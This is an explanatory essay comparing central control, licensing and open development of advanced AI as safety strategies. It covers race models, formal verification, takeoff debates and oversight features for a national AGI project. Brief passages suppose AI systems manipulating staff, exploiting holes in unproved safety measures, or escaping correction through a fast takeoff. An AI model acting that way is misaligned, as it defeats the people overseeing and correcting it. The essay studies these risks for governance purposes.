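# Centrally controlled versus distributed development of advanced AI as a safety strategy

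## What central control, distributed development and formal guarantees mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Companies and research laboratories are competing to build AGI, and some prominent AI researchers think it could do harm on a very large scale. Somebody might use it as a weapon, or it might be poorly aligned. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend.

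Some proposals for lowering that risk concern who builds advanced AI. Under central control, one body builds the most advanced AI or decides who may build it. Under distributed development, many independent developers build it, and none can veto the others. Supporters of central control tend to worry about race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to spend less on safety to finish first. Supporters of distributed development tend to worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check.

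Other proposals address how anyone could know that an AI system is safe. A formal guarantee is a statement about a system that has been mathematically proved to hold under stated assumptions. Chip designers routinely rely on such proofs. The hope of having them for advanced AI goes back at least to 2001 and the "Friendly AI" of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that wanted AI to stay benevolent as it improved itself. It continues in the research programme known since 2024 as guaranteed safe AI.

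### From one project to open weights

Under the most centralized arrangement, only one project may train the most advanced models. That project could be national, shared by an alliance, or international. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western efforts, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for an international project.

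A little further along, a regulator licenses a few developers. They remain separate companies and may compete hard, but each needs permission to train a model above some level of capability or computing power. The next step is a market of closed companies. Each keeps its models on its own servers and sells access, and anyone with enough money and chips can join. At the far end, developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, change and run. Even this falls short of open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open AI, found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

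Where an arrangement falls depends on whether somebody has the authority to stop the developers, so the number of developers is a poor guide. Twelve licensed companies are under central control if one office can revoke every licence, while an arrangement with only two companies is closer to distributed development if they answer to nobody.

Several levels of access lie between a closed model and an open-weight one. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes models whose existence is known only to a select group, models that outsiders can query over the internet, models that approved researchers can study, and downloads with some components held back. Developers cannot always keep access at the level they chose. Meta restricted the parameters of its language model LLaMA to researchers approved case by case, but somebody leaked them within a week. Google researchers withheld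 the code for a technique for copying artistic styles because of its potential for misuse, but one person reproduced the technique in eleven days and published it.

In late 2026 the field is a mixture of closed companies and open-weight releases, with very few organisations at the front. In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the leaders and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, about six, while acknowledging that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This means a great many organisations outside the leading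 group can work with models close to the best.

### Four things to centralise separately

"Centralised AI" can refer to central control of at least four things: the training of models, access to the trained models, the safety rules, and ownership of the benefits. A government could centralise any one of these without the others. Seger and colleagues divide "democratising" AI in nearly the same way. They noticed that companies used the word to promise different things, and sorted the promises into wider development, wider use, shared governance and shared profits.

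In practice, the four can be centralized to different degrees. A model that helps chemists discover drugs can also find new toxins, and few people would gain much from using it themselves, so there is a good case for restricting access to a handful of designated researchers. The benefits could still be spread widely, because the medicines could go to everyone. Forethought describes a different combination, in which one project does all the training but many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.

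Centralised rules with dispersed training is probably the most familiar combination, since states treat many other industries this way. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses "centralisation" only for rules, meaning the degree to which a single institution oversees and regulates a technology. It also treats centralisation as a spectrum. World trade is near the centralised end, under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate and sometimes overlapping treaties cover the environment.

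Seger and colleagues discuss sharing the benefits of AI through taxation or a "Windfall Clause", a pledge that binds a company to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when those profits exceed a large share of the world's economic output, such as 1%. Such a clause does not affect who trains models or who may use them.

The term "decentralised AI" is just as ambiguous. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) use it to mean distributing votes on AI projects, funding for them and ownership of data through blockchains (shared public ledgers that no single party can alter). All three work at Algovera, which funds AI projects in this way. Under their definition, an enormous model trained in a single data centre could still count as decentralised if a community had voted to train it there.

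The four are not fully independent, though. An organisation with the only advanced model in the world is well placed to renegotiate the terms on which others use it, a point Forethought makes about its own suggestion. A single project sells access because a policy requires it to, and that policy is easier to reverse than the competitive pressure that makes rival projects sell access. The goals can also conflict if the public gets a real say over AI and uses it to restrict a dangerous model, because shared governance then reduces wider development.

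The dispute over central control and safety is mainly about training and the rules that govern it. A capable system can do damage inside its developer's own network before any customer uses it, so decisions about customer access come too late to prevent that.

### A tank that never overflows

A formal guarantee is easiest to understand through a small example. A computer controls the flow of water into a tank, and the tank's owner wants it never to overflow. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) gives a compact version of this classic example.

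Call the capacity of the tank M and the current water level x. The controller chooses a flow f, holds it for a while, then looks at the level again and chooses afresh. The time between choices is never longer than ε. The controller follows one rule:

f ≤ (M − x) / ε

The controller never sets a flow rate high enough to fill the tank before its next adjustment. If a 1,000-litre tank contains 940 litres and the controller acts at least every 10 seconds, it may let in at most 6 litres a second.

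The specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, requires that a level that starts within the tank's limits stays within them. A short proof shows that the tank never overflows. At a time t after a choice, the level is x + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the water is not rising, so the tank cannot overflow. If f is positive, then t is at most ε, so the water added is at most f·ε. The rule keeps f·ε at or below M − x, so the level never passes M. The next choice therefore also starts from a level no higher than M, and the same reasoning applies to every later interval.

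The proof covers every flow that the rule allows, as long as the assumptions hold. No amount of testing could do the same, because a tester who watches the tank for a year learns only about the flows that occurred that year.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the general pattern of formal verification. A verifier is a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. AI researchers usually call the environment model a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier returns "yes" or "no". A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks the property. A "yes" sometimes comes with a proof certificate, which is a record of the proof. A simple program can check this record without relying on trust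 in whoever wrote it.

The counterexamples are also useful. In *HyPLC* (2019), researchers translated the existing control code of a water-treatment testbed into a form that a verifier could handle, and added equations describing the water. The code was unsafe because either tank could overflow at some combinations of flow rates when both valves were open. The researchers tightened the conditions for opening the valves, proved the new version safe and translated it back into code that the plant's controllers could run.

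Suppose the gauge on the 1,000-litre tank sticks at 900 litres when the true level is 940. The controller calculates that it can add 10 litres a second, and after ten seconds 40 litres have overflowed. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that x is the water level, and the controller used the gauge reading instead. A computer that freezes for 15 seconds causes the same problem by violating the assumption about ε.

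An engineer who knows that gauges fail can weaken the assumption by allowing for an error of up to 50 litres. The controller then subtracts 50 from the remaining room it calculates. With the gauge at 900, it allows 5 litres a second, and the true level reaches 990. The drawback is that the tank never quite fills when the gauge is working. The new proof also still assumes that the error stays within 50 litres. Seshia and colleagues recommend designing systems to monitor their own assumptions as they run, so that the operator at least knows when the guarantee has lapsed.

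*Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, shows how heavily a safety proof can depend on an assumption. The paper models a real water-treatment testbed and proves it safe as long as every part obeys its controller. If an attacker takes over a single actuator, such as a pump or a motorised valve, the original design is unsafe. Changes to the control system make it provably safe against any attack on one actuator, but no control logic can make it safe against an attacker who controls two.

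The specification can also be wrong. A controller that keeps the inlet shut for ever satisfies "the tank never overflows" but leaves the town without water. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates validating that the specified properties are desirable from verifying that the system has them. A verifier can only do the second. Common sense is enough to validate the specification for a tank. But for an AI system that writes software, runs experiments and talks to millions of people, nobody has a specification of "harmless" nearly as precise as "x ≤ M", and the model of its environment would have to cover much of the world.

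### Why proof bears on who may build

A proof covers only the system it describes. A proof that one town's water tank never overflows doesn't protect people who live beside the next town's tank. A flood from a tank is local, but if an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone, proving one system safe would not protect people from the others. Safety would then also depend on who controls the development of those other systems.

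If only proved designs are safe, it is not enough for one careful developer to produce one, because a careless developer could still run something else. Somebody has to be able to stop the unproved designs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept the general point that solving the technical problem is insufficient if the solution is not in use globally. They would require developers to demonstrate safety once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. Enforcing that requirement takes a body that can refuse a developer permission, which is already a form of central control, though it need not involve a single project.

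The weak point in this argument is its premise. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) defends a strong version of it, that hostile AGIs will very probably find and exploit the holes in any system without a proof of safety. Someone who believes that testing, monitoring and ordinary security can reduce the risk to a tolerable level has much less reason to want a veto over every unproved system.

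The same mathematics can also be used to argue for having many developers. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, takes little computation and doesn't require trusting its author. A false proof would fail the check whether it came from a rival company, a hostile state or an AI system of doubtful alignment. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme relies on this asymmetry. Software would carry a proof that it meets a set of safety requirements, and powerful chips would not run software without one. They compare this to drug approval, where many companies develop medicines but all must meet the same standard before selling them. The scheme would even cover open-weight models, because a user who downloaded and altered one would still need a proof to run it on these chips.

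This would let many developers work without joining a single project or trusting each other much. It would still require central control, because somebody has to write the standard and every maker of powerful chips has to build it in. Whoever could amend the standard would hold a good deal of power. Of the four things that can be centralised, training could stay dispersed, while the rules and the machinery that enforces them became more centralised than in almost any existing industry.

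Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems that eventually come with proofs will mostly not be neural networks, the kind of system behind today's leading models, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. But their path to safety begins with using AI to discover the algorithms and knowledge that the proved systems will contain, and that AI would likely be neural networks. Someone would therefore be running powerful unproved AI before the first proved system existed, and a rule that admits only proved designs does not settle who that should be.

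## How the number of developers changes the risk

Suppose each project that builds advanced AI has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the projects succeed or fail independently. One project avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. All n projects avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project carries a 10% risk (p = 0.1), five projects carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To bring the total back down to 10%, each would have to cut its risk to about 2.1%. There could be more than five projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though very few organisations are near the frontier today.

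This is the simplest argument for central control, but it assumes that projects fail independently, which is doubtful because AI developers use similar designs, data and training methods. Suppose all five projects rely on one alignment technique, the technique has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and nothing else can go wrong. Then the projects all fail or all succeed, and the risk stays at 10% however many there are. The real risk is presumably somewhere between this case and full independence. If each project has a 10% total risk of failure, including a 5% chance of failing through a flaw shared by all, five projects together carry a risk of about 27.5%.

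The formula also assumes that one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but the other systems might be able to contain it. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if at least three of the five systems fail, because a sound majority can always stop a bad minority. With independent failures at 10% each, the risk drops to 0.9%, which makes five projects more than ten times safer than one. A flaw shared by all five would raise the risk from 0.9% to 10%, whereas in the earlier case it lowered the risk. Whether similarity between systems improves safety therefore depends on whether they are relied on to contain each other.

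Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), doubts that they would. He points out that having many competing humans around did little to protect the other hominid species. AI systems could also interact in unexpected ways, and attack may be easier than defence. For example, a cheap engineered microorganism might wreck the natural environment and be too expensive for anyone to guard against. If such a weapon exists, one bad system is enough and the 41% stands, but that figure is much too high if defenders can spot an attack and repair the damage in time.

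### The most optimistic actor decides

Well-intentioned developers can also cause harm, because they judge the same risk differently. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on a personal judgement of whether the step is worth taking, somebody will take it more often than is best for the group.

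Suppose five laboratories each know how to build a model whose release would do one unit of net harm. None of them knows this. Each independently estimates the effect of release, and the estimates are right on average but have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single laboratory will wrongly conclude that release is beneficial about 16% of the time. If any of the five can release the model, the chance that at least one does is 58%. In effect, the laboratory with the most overoptimistic estimate makes the decision. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

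If only one body decides whether to release a model, the risk depends on how that body decides. A lone director who makes the same kind of estimate would still release the harmful model 16% of the time, while a majority vote of the five laboratories would release it 3% of the time. The vote does better because it pools five judgements, and the laboratories could get much of the same benefit without a central body by sharing their judgements with each other. A laboratory that learns four others have examined the same model and held it back has good reason to doubt its own estimate. Under the principle of conformity in the paper's title, laboratories should defer to the group in this way.

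Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because it blocks too many good models. If the model would do one unit of good and each laboratory had a veto, all five would approve it only 42% of the time, and the most pessimistic laboratory would decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, defends people who act without the consent of the rest. Its defense seems right for most technology, since people can withdraw a bad product and a veto would block a lot of good ones. It is less convincing for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

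### A race between teams

So far p has been fixed. The race argument is that p rises with competition, because developers cut back on safety to finish first. The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

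A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level s. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

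- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains s·e·ε/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Setting the two amounts equal gives

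s = µ / (e·n)

and a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(e·n), or zero if µ is at least e·n. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a risk of 50% and five teams a risk of 80%. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

Lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk. With µ = 1, halving e lowers the risk from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two. Raising µ, the importance of capability, also lowers the risk, because skimping on safety then gives a team less of an advantage.

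Information about capabilities does harm in most cases. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 4, their formulas give these disaster risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
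| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how far behind the runner-up is. A close runner-up forces the leader to cut safety, and close races are fairly common. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut safety, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

That also explains the one case in the table where extra teams lower the danger, from 4.7% to 4.0%. The more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be a weak one that gambled. The danger falls only with private information, fairly low enmity and a large role for capability. With µ = 1 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the most useful way to influence the number of teams is usually to encourage them to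 merge.

A lone team in this model has no rivals, so it chooses total safety and never causes a disaster. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which leave out disasters caused by ignorance, bad management or a government in a hurry, all of which could happen to a single project. The model does show how much danger rivalry can add when every team knows how to be safe.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what the opponent had just done. However, this was a game, and nobody's company or life was at stake.

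### How later models change the answer

The harm from information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker team sometimes finishes first. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut it. The paper finds that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory.

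Rivals that can observe each other can also react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, an all-out race is the only equilibrium in which firms respond just to the current state. At moderate levels, the firms may either race or hold back together, and at high levels, holding back is an equilibrium but racing is not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other responds. Secrecy therefore raises the danger in this model, although it lowers the danger in most versions of the 2013 model.

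A philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues for restraint with much simpler mathematics. W is the value of winning, D is the loss from a catastrophe, and q is the probability that a new superintelligence causes one. If your rival has paused, building alone is worth (1 − q)·W − q·D to you and pausing too is worth nothing, so pausing is better when q is greater than W/(W + D). Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual pause once q passes 10%. Each side still has to be confident that the other has really paused, which the essay identifies as the hard part.

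The models disagree most about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case. In its model, all players face the same unknown danger threshold, and a catastrophe occurs if the least restrained player crosses it. With N players, the benefit to a player of loosening its restraint slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. When there are more players, a slightly stronger system is less likely to change who wins, but a player's loss from a catastrophe stays almost the same. Two players are the worst case only if players would lose more in a catastrophe than they would gain by winning. If they would gain more by winning, the formula makes three players worse than two.

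*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which Polborn co-wrote a year later, reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A firm that can convincingly commit to caution should make its rivals slow down too, and so should a cautious public project.

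*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them, and safety knowledge builds up with time, so going slower is safer. Gan assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe with three racing laboratories, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The risk falls to 53% with two laboratories and rises to 81% with four or five.

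Removing one of the three competitors reduces the risk much less than a common speed limit set at the pace that is best for all three jointly. At that pace, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18 and the risk falls to 6%, but the companies would have to be very patient. A common rule that can add at most twelve months leaves the risk at 47%, not much better than having one competitor fewer. Gan also doubts that safety audits are enough on their own. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, only lowers the risk to about 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. He applies this argument to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

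The results of these models depend on assumptions their authors chose, not on measurements of the real world. On the whole, the results support having fewer developers, with Polborn's 2025 model as the clearest exception. But most of the benefit people hope for from a single project comes from removing the pressure to hurry. In Gan's model, a rule that binds separate companies can also remove that pressure, if it binds all of them and allows a long enough delay. Central control of the rules therefore looks more valuable than central control of training.

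### Competition that rewards safety

In most industries, competition doesn't make products steadily more dangerous. Customers avoid airlines that crash, and a company can win business by being the safe choice. Anyone who uses a race model to argue for central control has to explain why AI would be different.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed. Either may skip safety precautions to go faster, but with some probability the public finds out and nobody buys the unsafe product. Suppose that skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. Against a careful rival, it gets two thirds of the market if it escapes notice and nothing if it doesn't, compared with half if it is careful. Considering market share alone, being careful is better on average when the chance of exposure is above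 25%. The model also includes a large prize for finishing the race, which raises that threshold.

The incentive to be careful depends on who suffers when a careless developer fails. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the same kind, only the careless developer suffers a setback. Caution is then a competitive advantage, since a developer can win because a rival failed. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, so careful teams gain nothing from having been careful.

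Markets probably handle some AI failures well, such as a coding assistant that deletes customers' files, because they quickly cost the maker money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. The first catastrophe would come too late for customers to learn from it, so competition can reward catastrophe prevention only if something earlier and smaller exposes the careless developer, such as an inspection, a leak or a near miss that becomes public.

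Companies may also hold back out of self-interest, letting a rival release first so they can learn from what happens. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms whose systems might be unsafe. If tests before release are poor and the two systems are very similar, firms may wait too long. But when the tests are good and being first is valuable, similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, and a firm that waits will then find that its rival already holds the market. Common designs reduce the number of independent failures, as the opening calculation showed, but under these conditions they also encourage firms to release sooner.

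### What openness does to the race

Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, methods and insights as soon as is feasible. Openness narrows the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the state of the art.

Bostrom worries mainly that when competitors are close behind, the leading developer can't pause for safety work without losing its lead. Suppose that a control mechanism takes six months to build and test, and that nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI is finished. A developer two years ahead could do the work and still be first, but one only two months ahead would have to choose between the work and its lead. A safety measure that makes an AI run a hundred times slower would create the same problem. And if enough competitors are close behind, at least one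 will probably be willing to go ahead without the safeguards.

Raschka put the best open-weight model three months behind the leading closed models. If that were the leader's entire lead, a six-month pause would be enough to lose it. If the lead is larger than is publicly known, only the leading laboratories know whether they can stop without losing it.

Bostrom thinks that publishing safety techniques and being open about a project's goals are probably good, and that letting outsiders help with safety work is desirable. Open development also makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He is unsure whether open development would produce AI systems that could keep each other in check, because although there would be more developers, they would be more likely to build on the same code and share the same flaw.

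Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the race. If every laboratory immediately publishes every capability finding, none can get ahead, so no laboratory gains from moving faster. Each finding also brings the whole industry closer to danger, and each laboratory takes all of that added danger into account because its own research now sets the pace for everyone. In the model, the laboratories slow to the pace they would have agreed on jointly.

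Bostrom and Gan describe different degrees of openness. In Gan's ideal case, no developer can hold anything back. Bostrom considers a world where research is more open than it would otherwise be, but one developer can still finish a few weeks ahead of the others. Gan concedes that real releases come with a delay, that companies keep some research private, and that publication helps foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Actual open-weight releases look much more like Bostrom's case. Requiring developers to publish everything immediately would involve a good deal of central control, because somebody would have to check that they did.

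### Whether one project could outrun the world

Many of these arguments depend on how large a lead one project could build. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, debated this at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Yudkowsky thought that one project could get far ahead of all the others. An AI that can improve its own design gets better at making improvements, so each advance speeds up the next. It might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or even hours, before anybody could copy it. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans build rockets. A modest change in design had made an enormous difference in ability, and a small team might find the next such change.

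Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a very large stock of knowledge and tools, and that no single insight replaces it. No project builds all of that alone; projects buy from and copy each other, and hire each other's staff. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, and Hanson thought that machine intelligence could do the same. But he expected a large part of the world to speed up together, rather than one basement laboratory overtaking everyone.

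Both of them could imagine very rapid progress, but they disagreed about whether it would stay within one project. The speed of progress determines how much of an advantage a head start gives. A project three months ahead of its nearest rival is 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. In Gan's scenario, the laboratories take about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to AI that surpasses human scientists, and only about three months to cover the second. A rival three months behind would be halfway there when the leader finished.

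The record so far favours Hanson. Several companies have stayed close to the front for years, and open-weight models follow them within months. An article in Lawfare observes that knowledge leaks, and that when the leader speeds up, its competitors often catch up faster. The best argument for Yudkowsky's view today is that AI has begun to help build AI. As Choi and colleagues note, a laboratory with better internal models than its competitors makes faster progress on the next ones. Rivals also find it harder to copy a model that its developer has not released.

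If Yudkowsky is right, the number of developers matters mainly before the takeoff. After that, only the safety of the winning system matters, as in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, and no other system can correct its mistakes. Rules adopted only after the first accident would be useless. Central control would have to start early and cover every project that might set off a takeoff, including small ones. It would also put whoever ran the winning project in charge of nearly everything.

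If Hanson is right, a single project's knowledge would leak, so it could not rely on its lead to keep others out. Its government would have to hold competitors back with laws and chip controls for as long as the arrangement lasted. A single project would also be less necessary, since failures would tend to be smaller and regulators would have time to learn from them. But many capable systems would exist side by side, and the 41% from the opening calculation would apply wherever attack is easier than defence. Hanson's view therefore weakens the case for a single project much more than the case for common rules on the most dangerous uses.

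A government can decide without being certain which view is right, but one mistake would be easier to correct than the other. If it set up a single project and Hanson turned out to be right, it would have wasted money and lost the benefits of competition, but it could still break up the project if the people running it gave up control. It would have no time to reverse its decision if it had left development open and Yudkowsky turned out to be right.

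## How a single or restricted AI project would work

A government that wanted to limit who builds advanced AI could choose from several designs, which differ in who builds the AI, who has to stop, who decides whether to go ahead and who benefits. Most of them would not stop competing projects. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a national project, an international laboratory and a treaty organisation would all leave competitors free to carry on, unless governments also banned the competing work or made it much harder. Without such measures, developers would still be under pressure to hurry, and a single project would lose much of its purpose.

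### A national project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Only a few congressional leaders knew of it, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death.

In the AGI version, the US government would run the only American project, with many staff from the leading companies. Those companies could no longer train their own frontier models (the most capable ones), and other countries would have no part in the project. American officials would decide whether to train each new model and what to do with it. The United States would benefit first and would decide whether to share the benefits with anyone else.

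Supporters argue that one project can apply the same safeguards to every advanced model and keep those models away from terrorists. Companies may also be unable to protect their models from a determined foreign state without government help. Many supporters want the United States to have AGI before China does.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a national project with three alternatives and consider it unacceptably dangerous. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high, the same as under today's light regulation, because the government would be in an arms race with other countries. The risk of misuse falls from high to low, but the risks of war and of a bad regime becoming permanent rise from medium to high. These ratings are the judgement of two people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt instead.

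### From merger to deployment

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features that a national project would need to be reasonably safe: reporting duties, pause rules, an oversight board, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a project on verifying treaties, and a plan for automated research. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise. She based the features on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on precedents from nuclear power, aviation and intelligence work, but nobody has yet tested them on an AGI project.

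To start the project, the president might use the Defense Production Act to bring in the companies. The Act lets the government compel companies to accept national defence contracts, and lets it control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project took all the computing power needed for frontier training, no company could train a frontier model elsewhere, even though the companies stayed in private hands. Whether the Act allows this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

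Suppose the project wants to train a larger model than ever before. The technical team first presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It could rest on a thorough understanding of the model's inner workings or on a formal guarantee. The board must approve the case by a supermajority. It votes again after pre-training (the long first phase in which the model learns from a huge body of data), before staff start using the model, and each time somebody wants to give the model more access, such as an internet connection.

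The AGI board would consist of civilian technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members to the nuclear board, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy can reject the nuclear board's recommendations, but Congress would have to make the AGI board's decisions binding.

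During training, the technical team would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used to train the model grows by a set factor, and whenever the model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for pausing, so that the leadership gets some warning. Urgent reports would go through a channel like CRITIC, the system American agencies use to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

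Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The request goes to one designated colleague, who has no contact with the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the threat looks credible, the board learns of it a few hours later and decides whether to resume. An employee could misuse this power to sabotage the project, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the risk is probably worth taking, because a model might become dangerous within hours and a longer pause would still need senior approval.

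An audit team checks whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate risk team estimates the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people who want to proceed do not also produce the estimates. The geopolitics division tracks rival countries' progress and is also separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. The division also prepares for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup by people inside the project.

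Once the board has approved a model for internal use, the most tempting way to use it is for AI research. The plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems can have and how much they may speed up the project. If they made development thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review the work. The board judges only whether a use is technically safe. The rest of the government makes strategic decisions, such as how to use an approved model against a rival.

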